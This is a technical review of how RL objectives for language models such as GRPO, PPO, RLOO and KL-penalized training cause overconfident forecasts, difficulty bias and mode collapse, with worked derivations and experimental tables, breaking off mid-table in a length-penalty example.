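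Normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues point out that developers usually divide by one standard deviation computed over a whole batch, whereas GRPO computes one for each question. When a model forecasts an event with a random outcome, GRPO's divisor therefore depends on how the event turns out. Bereket and Leskovec show that this makes the model extremely overconfident.

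### Training models to forecast chancy events

Bereket and Leskovec asked models to forecast the probability of an event and used the forecast's log score as the reward. They compared GRPO, GRPO without the division by the spread of rewards, RLOO and PPO on two tasks.

The simpler task had 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Each category had a hidden probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the answer to each question was yes with that probability. The "language model" wrote a single token, a number from 0.01 to 0.99. It had a separate adjustable parameter for each number in each category, so nothing in its design prevented it from learning the right probabilities.

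For the other task, they trained Qwen3-4B on data from a CRISPR experiment in which biologists had suppressed about 2,000 genes one at a time. Each prompt named a suppressed gene and 15 marker genes for some trait of the cell, and the model output the probability, from 1 to 99 percent, that suppressing the gene had strongly affected the trait. They tested the model on genes whose suppression did not appear in the training data.

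In the table, accuracy is the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50 percent. AUROC compares the forecasts for events that happened with those for events that did not.

| | Calibration error, artificial | AUROC | Accuracy | Calibration error, genes | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
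| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial questions, GRPO pushed the forecast to 99 percent for every category with a true probability above 50 percent and to 1 percent for every category below it. A calibration error of 0.24 is expected from such forecasts, because the events given a 99 percent chance happen about 75 percent of the time. Accuracy did not fall, since the forecasts stayed on the correct side of 50 percent. AUROC fell because the model no longer distinguished a 60 percent chance from a 90 percent chance.

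The first two rows of the table differ only in the division, so comparing them gives strong evidence that the division causes the overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause. On the artificial questions, GRPO was equally overconfident with ten gradient steps per batch and with one, where clipping has no effect. On the gene data, they probably made GRPO look worse by testing every method at the training step that was best for the other three, although GRPO's reward on validation data had started to fall much earlier.

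### Why the balance point moves

All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.7, and half of the forecasts are 0.68 and half are 0.72. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.386 and −0.329, so the higher forecast's reward is 0.029 above the group's average. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards are −1.139 and −1.273, so the higher forecast's reward is 0.067 below the average. Its expected advantage is $0.7\times0.029-0.3\times0.067$, which is about zero. A proper score should balance this way at the true probability, with the larger loss in the rarer outcome.

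The division removes the difference in size. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.029 if the event happens and 0.067 if it does not, so the higher forecast gets an advantage of +1 or −1. Its expected advantage becomes $0.7-0.3=0.4$, and training raises the forecast. The push is just as strong at other forecasts:

| Forecasts in the group | Expected advantage of the higher one, no division | With division |
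|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 0.68 and 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 and 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.40 |

The same holds for any group of forecasts in a narrow range. Let $p$ be the true probability, $m$ the group's average forecast and $s$ the standard deviation of the forecasts. The rewards then have a standard deviation of about $s/m$ if the event happens and $s/(1-m)$ if it does not. The expected advantage of a forecast $c$ is approximately

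$$\text{without division: }\ (c-m)\,\frac{p-m}{m(1-m)}\qquad\qquad \text{with division: }\ (c-m)\,\frac{2p-1}{s}$$

The first expression changes sign when the average forecast passes the true probability, so forecasts settle there. The sign of the second depends only on whether $p$ is above or below one half, so forecasts move toward 1 for events that are more likely than not and toward 0 for events that are less likely than not.

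Within a narrow range, dividing by the spread of rewards in effect replaces the log score with the distance between forecast and outcome, the improper reward from the start of this report. It also cancels the slopes of the Brier score, with the same result. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in their calculations for the Brier score and suspect that it affects strictly proper scores in general.

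The bias is absent when a model's forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the rewards then vary equally under both outcomes. It appears as training narrows the forecasts. In Bereket and Leskovec's calculations for an event with probability 0.7, GRPO overrated overconfident forecasts once the model's forecasts clustered around 0.7, and overrated them more once the model was overconfident.

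### Forecasts with more than two outcomes

*AlphaBet* extends the analysis to events with several possible outcomes. For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaling the results to sum to one. In the example, forecasts near 0.7 give a new target of about 0.84. Once forecasts reach 0.84, the target rises to about 0.93, so the forecasts never reach the target.

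With three or more outcomes, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. It always sharpens the target when the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, as in the example.

*AlphaBet* also reports a test on real events from the prediction market Polymarket, using GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searches news articles before it forecasts. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and lower is better. When the reward was the log score, the model's Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made the forecasts worse. When the reward was the Brier score, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, though some of that gap came from invalid forecasts, which numbered 121 with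 the division and 3 without it.

Accuracy, the share of events for which the model's top choice was correct, did not differ significantly in either comparison, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

### Extra weight on very easy and very hard questions

With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. If four of eight responses are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles each advantage. If only one of the eight is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the division multiplies each advantage by about three. In a group of 64 with one correct response, it multiplies each advantage by about eight.

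Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the multiplier for large groups as $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is now the model's success rate on the question. The multiplier is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and about 4.6 at 5 or 95 percent. The division therefore changes the goal from the average success rate to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, a result they credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Raising the success rate on a question by 10 percentage points counts the same under the expected reward wherever it starts, but it raises that question's $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ by 0.20 when it starts at 50 percent and by 0.34 when it starts at 5 percent.

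A model that solves every question maximizes both objectives, so this bias is milder than the one in forecasting, where dividing by the spread of rewards changes which forecast scores best. The bias matters mainly when the model can't improve on every question at once.

To estimate the size of the effect, Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 problems from Big-Math. With very large groups, problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent would contribute 13.9 percent of the total update without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because many groups for these problems contained only correct or only incorrect answers and had no effect on the update.

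The simulation also shows a possible benefit of dividing by the spread. It replaced the language model with 6,000 artificial questions, each with one adjustable parameter. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the questions was 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. However, the division at least doubles every advantage, so some of this gain may come from larger steps.

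### Biased estimates from small groups

Even without the division, an advantage based on a small group can be a biased estimate. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the advantage calculated from the model's true success rate. The comparison covers only groups with both right and wrong responses, since other groups produce no update. In those groups, correct answers to hard questions get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy questions get too small a penalty.

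Suppose the success rate is 5 percent and the group has eight responses. A correct response should have an advantage of 0.95, but any group that contains one has an average reward of at least 0.125 instead of 0.05, so its expected advantage is only 0.83. In groups with both correct and wrong responses, a wrong response has an average advantage of about −0.145 instead of −0.05.

The bias that Yang and colleagues describe does not by itself push the expected update for a question in a wrong direction. A correct response gets seven-eighths of its proper credit, a harmless reduction that comes from including the response in its own group's average. Wrong responses get nearly three times the proper penalty in mixed groups, but about 70 percent of them are in groups with no correct response, where they get no penalty. Averaged over all groups, their penalty is also seven-eighths of its proper size.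 Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the average error is zero when all groups are counted.

They also prove that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. In a group of eight, a normalized advantage can't exceed $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65, but a correct response to the question above would get about 4.36 if GRPO used the true success rate. Small groups therefore limit how much extra weight the division gives very hard questions.

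Yang and colleagues propose a correction that tracks the model's accuracy over past batches and uses it to give more weight to hard questions and less to easy ones. Adding it to GRPO and related methods improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but the improvement could have come from more practice on hard questions rather than from removing a bias.

### Why developers keep the division

The division can help a model learn faster. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it sets a suitable step size for each question. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the curvature of a question's expected reward is low when its rewards vary little. The gradient then changes slowly, so the larger step that the division produces is less likely to overshoot.

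Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. After 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems was higher with the division, by about 3 percentage points on an easier set and about 7 on a harder one. The gap later narrowed but did not close. Using one standard deviation for the whole batch worked less well than using a separate one for each question. They found no clear difference with a 7B model that could already solve most of its training problems.

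Other results on mathematics suggest that this division often makes little difference. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a 4B Qwen model trained with right-or-wrong rewards averaged 23.4 percent on four competition benchmarks with the division and 23.5 percent without it. Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by length, did not reduce reasoning performance either.

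Keeping the division is therefore reasonable for mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. There is little reason to keep it for forecasting, since removing it fixed calibration without lowering accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch might be a workable compromise, because it would hardly depend on how any single event turned out.

### Questions with fixed answers

The overconfidence result does not carry over directly to mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, because the model states no probability and the responses in a group can succeed or fail separately. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is nearly the same each time the model attempts the question, so dividing by it changes the size of the question's update but not its direction.

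The result could still apply when the reward also scores stated confidence. If a model gives the same answer in every response, all the responses are right or wrong together, like forecasts of one event. If such a model is right on 70 percent of many questions, dividing by the spread of rewards would push its confidence toward 100 percent. This supports Tan and colleagues' decision to leave out the division in their experiments.

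Models trained with GRPO on questions with fixed answers become overconfident, but researchers have attributed this to causes other than dividing by the spread of rewards. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on AIME 2024 from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and worsened its calibration. The paper attributes this to a reward that depends only on correctness. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) similarly attributes overconfidence to advantages that depend only on the reward and not on the model's uncertainty.

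*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests that overconfidence comes from the responses sampled during training. On classification questions, the model assigned a probability close to 1 to its final answer in almost every sampled response, whether or not the answer was right. This left GRPO with no well-calibrated responses to reinforce, and removing the division by the spread of rewards would not have produced any. A direct test would be to train the same model on fixed-answer questions with and without the division, then compare both confidence and accuracy.

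## Loss of variety under a reward with a KL penalty

A language model trained on rewards often gives much the same response each time it gets the same prompt. Researchers call this mode collapse when many other responses would be equally good. Rafailov and colleagues expected the KL penalty to preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that it often fails to do so because, with commonly used settings, the policy that scores best under the penalized objective has little variety. Mode collapse would then result even if training optimized the objective perfectly.

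### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $R(y)=\beta\log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The products in the denominator do not sum to one. Dividing each by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

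$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL term is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Training on this objective therefore amounts to matching a target distribution, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They interpret the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

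$Z$ cancels when two responses are compared:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

GX-Chen and colleagues draw most of their conclusions from this one line.

### Small differences in reward

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, only the reward term remains, and dividing it by a small $\beta$ makes it very large. The table gives the odds in favor of the better response under the best policy, for reward gaps of 0.1 and about 0.04. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second gap corresponds to the earlier example in which 51 percent of labelers prefer one response.

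| $\beta$ | Reward gap of 0.1 | 51–49 preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about $10^{43}$ to 1 | about $10^{17}$ to 1 |

At $\beta=1$, the best policy reproduces the labelers' split between the two responses. At $\beta=0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it almost never gives the less popular one. They confirmed the pattern by training a toy policy over 100 options. It converged on the option with the highest reward when $\beta$ was small, while a large $\beta$ made it cover more of the good options but also give more probability to bad ones.

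GRPO can reduce variety further because it divides rewards by their spread, so a negligible preference can have the same effect as a strong one.

### Equal rewards

With a verifiable reward, every correct answer earns 1, so the probabilities of any two correct answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 30 percent of the time, another 2 percent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives the two correct answers about 94 and 6 percent of the time and almost never answers wrongly. The first correct answer is still 15 times as likely as the second. Lowering $\beta$ makes wrong answers even rarer but doesn't change this ratio.

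Whether this counts as a loss of variety depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy varied, or "multimodal", only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability. The policy in the example fails that test, but the reference model's probabilities for the correct answers were just as uneven. Training removed the wrong answers and left the correct ones as varied as before. The result explains why training does not make rare correct answers common, but it does not explain why a model would stop giving correct answers that it used to give.

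### The value of β at which the preference switches

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which of them matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues work through a case with two good answers. The more common one has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05, and the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of about −5.95. The two are equally likely under the best policy when

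$$\beta=\frac{1-0.75}{-4.05-(-5.95)}\approx0.132$$

In the simulation, the preference switched between $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. By the formula, the common answer is 1.3 times as likely as the rare one at 0.15, and the rare answer is 1.8 times as likely as the common one at 0.10. At 0.01, the rare answer is about 11 billion times as likely. So the two coexist only in a fairly narrow range around 0.132. When many good answers differ in reward and reference probability, usually no single $\beta$ balances them all.

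### Why "reverse KL seeks modes" is not the full reason

A common explanation of mode collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. The penalty in this report is a "reverse" KL, which averages over the policy's own responses, while a "forward" KL averages over the reference model's responses. Textbooks describe minimizing the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and minimizing the forward KL as "mass covering".

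GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the shape of the target distribution matters more for language models than the direction of the KL divergence. In the textbook example, where direction does matter, a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two peaks. The curve cannot match both, so minimizing the reverse KL places it over one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it across the two. If the fitted distribution is flexible enough to match both peaks, minimizing either divergence gives the same exact match, and the paper argues that language models are closer to this case. A policy that exactly matches a target $\pi^*$ with a single peak will also have a single peak.

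Switching to a forward KL penalty also changes the target. The best policy becomes

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)}$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. With two equally likely responses, a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta=0.001$, the odds are about 200 to 1 instead of $10^{43}$ to 1. That is far less extreme, though the second response is still rare. With equal rewards, the denominators are the same, so correct answers again keep their old ratio. Either penalty can allow variety at a suitable $\beta$, and neither guarantees it.

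### A reward that equalizes good answers

If the target is at fault, the developer can write a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward only for responses that score at least some threshold $\tau$. Among these good responses, it picks the one that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, $z$. Every good response $y$ then receives

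$$\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

Putting this reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so all good responses become equally likely. The change in reward can be tiny. In the earlier example with two correct answers, at $\beta=0.01$, the reward for the rare one would be 1.027 instead of 1.

In the first language-model test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right. In all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which it already favored before this training. In many runs with MARA, it gave both numbers about equally often and was correct as often as with ordinary rewards.

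The ordinary runs collapsed further than the formula for $\pi^*$ predicts. Both numbers receive the same reward, so the optimal policy should produce them in the same ratio as the untrained model. Unless the untrained model almost never wrote 2, the optimum doesn't explain why these runs collapsed to a single answer.

The second test used open-ended prompts and a reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts and sampled ten responses to each test prompt. The table gives the average score from a separate reward model and the estimated number of meaningfully different responses among the ten:

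| | Reward on test prompts | Different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 |

MARA with a forward KL penalty did best on both measures, but this is weak evidence that it fixes collapse, because ordinary training barely reduced the number of different responses and the standard errors are about 0.25. A measure of diversity in meaning fell with training, from 0.220 to about 0.19, and neither version of MARA restored it.

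MARA's target equalizes probability across good responses, not across the ideas in them, so an answer that can be worded in more ways gets more total probability. If the reward checks only the final answer, a rambling solution that reaches the correct answer also counts as good, and it gets a large bonus because the reference model would almost never write it. A reward model that penalizes poor writing would limit this problem.

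### Collapse under plain reward maximization

Many recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. Without it, there is no single best policy, because a model that always gives the same correct answer gets as much reward as one that varies among all the correct answers. Which policy the model ends up with then depends on the training dynamics, as it does when several models minimize a loss equally well.

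*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes a policy with one adjustable score per answer. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the ratio between answers $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j$$

where $p$ is an answer's probability and $A$ its advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the model samples the likelier one more often and so reinforces it more often. Its lead therefore grows.

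The equation can be solved exactly for two correct answers and one wrong one. Suppose the model starts out wrong half the time and gives the two correct answers 30 and 20 percent of the time:

| Accuracy | Commoner answer's share of correct responses | Rarer answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 90% | 69% | 31% |
| 99% | 83% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% |

Much of the shift comes late in training, when accuracy hardly changes, so a developer could keep some variety by stopping early. The paper describes the ratio as growing exponentially, but with equal rewards it grows more slowly, because the advantages of correct answers shrink toward zero as wrong answers disappear. The paper also presents the result as independent of KL penalties, although its proof covers an objective without one. A KL penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back toward its value in the reference model.

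Sampling noise has a similar effect even when the correct answers start out equally likely. By chance, one is sampled more often, so training raises its probability more, which makes it more likely to be sampled again. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analyze a policy that chooses between several equally good options and one bad one. They prove that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, both GRPO and REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, converge with probability 1 to a single good option. The theorem describes the limit of infinite training and gives no estimate of how soon the collapse happens.

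In their 2023 post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn argued that a fixed reward can keep making an action more likely for as long as training lasts. They proposed a different definition of the advantage, under which the same reward produces only a limited change.

The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each response's reward by the fraction of responses in the group that give the same answer. If six of eight responses give correct answer A and two give correct answer B, and each originally earns a reward of 1, the reward for A becomes 1.33 and the reward for B becomes 4. In theory, each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its original reward.

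The paper tested this on Gemma-3 4B with three kinds of puzzle that have many valid solutions: causal graphs, three-dimensional block structures and Boolean expressions. The model trained with the paper's method recovered 44, 90 and 61 percent of the valid solutions, compared with 16, 32 and 10 percent after ordinary GRPO. GRPO's coverage was low even though both methods used a KL penalty. Because the model's recovery rate before training is not given, it is unclear how much of the missing variety GRPO removed.

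Dividing rewards by frequency requires a way to tell when two responses give the same answer. If a method treated every essay in a group as different, all the rewards would grow by the same factor, so their relative sizes would not change.

### When the model cannot match the best policy

GX-Chen and colleagues assume that a language model is flexible enough to match its target. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) questions this assumption for right-or-wrong rewards. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of its correct answers unchanged. The filtered model keeps all the variety among correct answers, but a model that writes one token at a time may be unable to reproduce it. To do so, the model would have to adjust its choices at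 every point where correct responses diverge, which is much harder than memorizing one correct response.

If the model cannot reach the ideal, it has to trade correctness against closeness to the reference model, and a small $\beta$ puts nearly all the weight on correctness. Dymetman argues that this drives training toward a few memorized answers.

He illustrates the argument with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so 9 of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, so it cannot check the first token when it writes the last. Starting from a reference model that is right about 35 percent of the time, training gave these results:

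| $\beta$ | Most likely sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model would give about 49 percent of its probability to correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

The policy's short memory explains why variety falls from nine sequences to about three, but not why it falls from three to one. To be correct every time, such a policy can use at most three sequences, because the second token must determine both the first and the last. If it used 000, 111 and 222 in their original proportions, it would be as accurate as a policy that always writes 000 and have a smaller KL penalty, so it would score higher at every $\beta$. The collapse onto 000 is therefore not the best this policy can do, and the path of training must have caused it.

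Another experiment by Dymetman supports this. When he gave the policy enough memory to represent the filtered model, training with a small $\beta$ still led to collapse. Accuracy improved so quickly at first that the policy converged to one answer before it could approach the varied solution. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse.

That suggests lowering $\beta$ gradually and no further than necessary. If the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, the best policy at $\beta=0.1$ is right 99.96 percent of the time. Lowering $\beta$ further can add almost no accuracy in theory, and it increases the risk of collapse in practice.

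Dymetman favors objectives that compare the policy directly with the filtered model, using the forward KL or a related divergence. These objectives reward the policy for covering all the correct answers, and he cites 2026 work by Kruszewski and colleagues in which such objectives improved diversity. But these objectives can reduce accuracy. In the three-token example, the policy closest to the filtered model by the forward KL is correct only 39 percent of the time.

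### Errors in the KL term

All these results assume that the training code applies the penalty in the formula. An exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible response, so developers estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examine two common estimates. With $r_t$ as the reference model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

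$$\text{K1}_t=-\log r_t,\qquad \text{K3}_t=r_t-1-\log r_t$$

Both give the right KL value on average, but training uses the gradient, which also depends on where the code puts the estimate. It can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number, or it can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it. Shah and colleagues worked out the four combinations for responses sampled from the current policy, then used them to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics:

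| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Accuracy collapsed, partly or completely |
| K3 | Loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable |

Putting the K1 estimate of the KL divergence in the loss has no average effect because its gradient averages to zero, as a baseline's does. A developer who sets $\beta=0.1$ in such code adds noise but no penalty, so the policy is exposed to the collapse that Dang and colleagues proved for training without a KL penalty.

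GRPO uses K3 in the loss. This penalty acts like a forward KL at each token, so the formula for $\pi^*$ does not describe GRPO exactly. It may protect variety better when rewards differ, as in the example with odds of 200 to 1. Shah and colleagues' main experiments measured accuracy and stability, not variety. K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss. For the Qwen model at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative gains were about 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions.

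### What a KL penalty preserves

Studies that find KL penalties preserve variety and studies that find they permit collapse mostly use different comparisons. Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good options keep their original proportions, which is the same result GX-Chen and colleagues derive for equal rewards. Dang and colleagues conclude that the penalty preserves diversity because training without it ends in a single option, while GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that it falls short of a policy that gives all good answers equally often.

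A KL penalty can therefore preserve variety that the reference model already has, much as it can limit growth in length, but it does not create variety. It preserves less when rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, when training settles early on one answer, or when the code applies a different penalty than intended.

The reference model may also have lost much of its variety before reinforcement learning begins. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, with no reward or KL penalty, and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem at several points in training. The solutions grew more alike as training continued. The chance that a single sampled solution was right kept rising, but the chance that at least one of several was right soon began to fall. A KL penalty toward such a model preserves its narrow range of answers. Averaging the weights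 of an early and a late version of the fine-tuned model recovered most of what was lost.

### Raters who prefer typical text

A rival explanation blames the people who label preference data. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that raters tend to prefer familiar text, even between responses of equal quality. They model the learned reward as the true quality plus $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $\alpha$ measures the strength of this typicality bias. The best policy then becomes

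$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

The exponent is greater than 1, so training exaggerates differences that were already in the reference model. If $\alpha=\beta$, a response that was 15 times as likely as an equally good rival becomes 225 times as likely. This explains how good responses can become less likely relative to other good responses at the optimum, which equal rewards alone do not explain. The objective magnifies a preference that comes from the raters, as it does with length in DPO.

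An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probability, has the opposite effect. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus with weight $\eta$ changes the exponent on the reference probability to $\beta/(\beta+\eta)$. With $\eta=\beta$ and no typicality bias, the ratio of 15 shrinks to about 3.9. The bonus also weakens the effect of the reward, so bad responses become more likely.

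Typicality bias cannot explain collapse where an automatic check sets the reward, as in the task of choosing 1 or 2. It is a more plausible cause in chat models, whose rewards come largely from human preferences. MARA's results do not help distinguish between the causes, because MARA replaces the rewards of all good responses and so removes any typicality bias among them as well.

Comparing the probabilities of pairs of equally good responses before and after training would be more informative. If the objective's optimum is the only influence and the rewards are unbiased, the log of the ratio between the two probabilities should stay the same. If the rewards have a typicality bias, it should grow by a factor of $1+\alpha/\beta$, which is larger when $\beta$ is smaller. If the path of training causes the loss of variety, the change in the ratio should differ between random seeds, continue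 as training continues, and sometimes favor the response that was rarer at first.

Researchers could measure how much variety is lost to raters' preference for typical text by training two models with the same reference model and KL code but different rewards. The first reward would come from a reward model trained on ordinary human labels, and the second would be the same reward minus the estimated typicality term. Any extra variety in the second model would be the amount lost to the raters' preference, as magnified by the chosen $\beta$. Repeating both runs at several values of $\beta$ would show how much this amount depends on the penalty's weight.

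## What can be calculated before training

A developer can derive some of the seven biases with a few lines of algebra before training. For others, the formula shows only that a bias is possible, and its size or direction depends on the model and the data.

### Four checks on an objective

A developer can examine a new objective in four steps:

1. Solve for the policy that scores best under the objective, and decide whether its behavior is acceptable.
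2. Write out the weight that each token, response and question receives in the update, and compare it with the gradient of the stated goal.
3. List the changes in behavior that the loss neither rewards nor penalizes.
4. Simulate the update on a toy problem whose right answer is already known.

Solving for the best policy reveals the incentive to guess, the confidence rewards that favor giving up, and the loss of variety when rewards differ and $\beta$ is small. It misses the effects of GRPO's two divisions, which are part of the update but not the stated goal. Writing out the weights in the update reveals the weak penalty on long wrong answers and the push toward overconfident forecasts. DPO's loss does not determine whether refusals disappear, because it depends only on the gap between two responses.

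Verbosity after preference training is the hardest case to calculate before training, because it depends on the difference in length between preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, which a developer has to measure first.

Simulation is most useful when the optimum looks harmless but training may not reach it. At the optimum under a KL penalty, equally rewarded correct answers should keep their original proportions, but Dymetman's small simulated policies collapsed onto one answer.

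When rewards are right-or-wrong, each question's weight is simpler to calculate. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update for a question points from the wrong responses toward the right ones, and that the update's size equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, the size is 0.43 with two correct responses and 0.50 with four. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the sizes would be the squares of these numbers, 0.19 and 0.25.

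An update that doesn't match the stated objective may still match a different one. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) describes how to derive the objective that a given advantage formula maximizes. A developer can then solve for the best policy under that objective. The method also works in the other direction, from an objective to an advantage formula. For example, to maximize the logarithm of the success rate, a developer would multiply GRPO's advantages by 2 on questions with a 20 percent success rate and by 0.5 on questions with an 80 percent success rate.

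### A worked example: GRPO with a length penalty

Developers often try to shorten a model's reasoning by subtracting a length penalty from its reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every response loses 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. Training uses GRPO as published, but without the KL penalty.

A problem that takes 20,000 tokens incurs a length penalty of 0.20. If the model has a 15 percent chance of solving it, trying has an expected reward of 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05, while giving up at once earns about 0. The policy that maximizes expected reward therefore abandons problems of this length when its chance of solving them is below 20 percent. This may suit a homework assistant, but not a model meant to make occasional breakthroughs on very hard problems.

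The weights show a larger problem. The table gives GRPO's advantages in groups of four responses, two short (1,000 tokens each) and two long (3,000 tokens each).

| Group | Short, right | Long, right | Short, wrong | Long, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 1.00 | −1.00 | – | – |
| Half right | 1.02 | 0.98 | −0.98 | −1.02 |
| All wrong | – | – | 1.00 | −1.00 |

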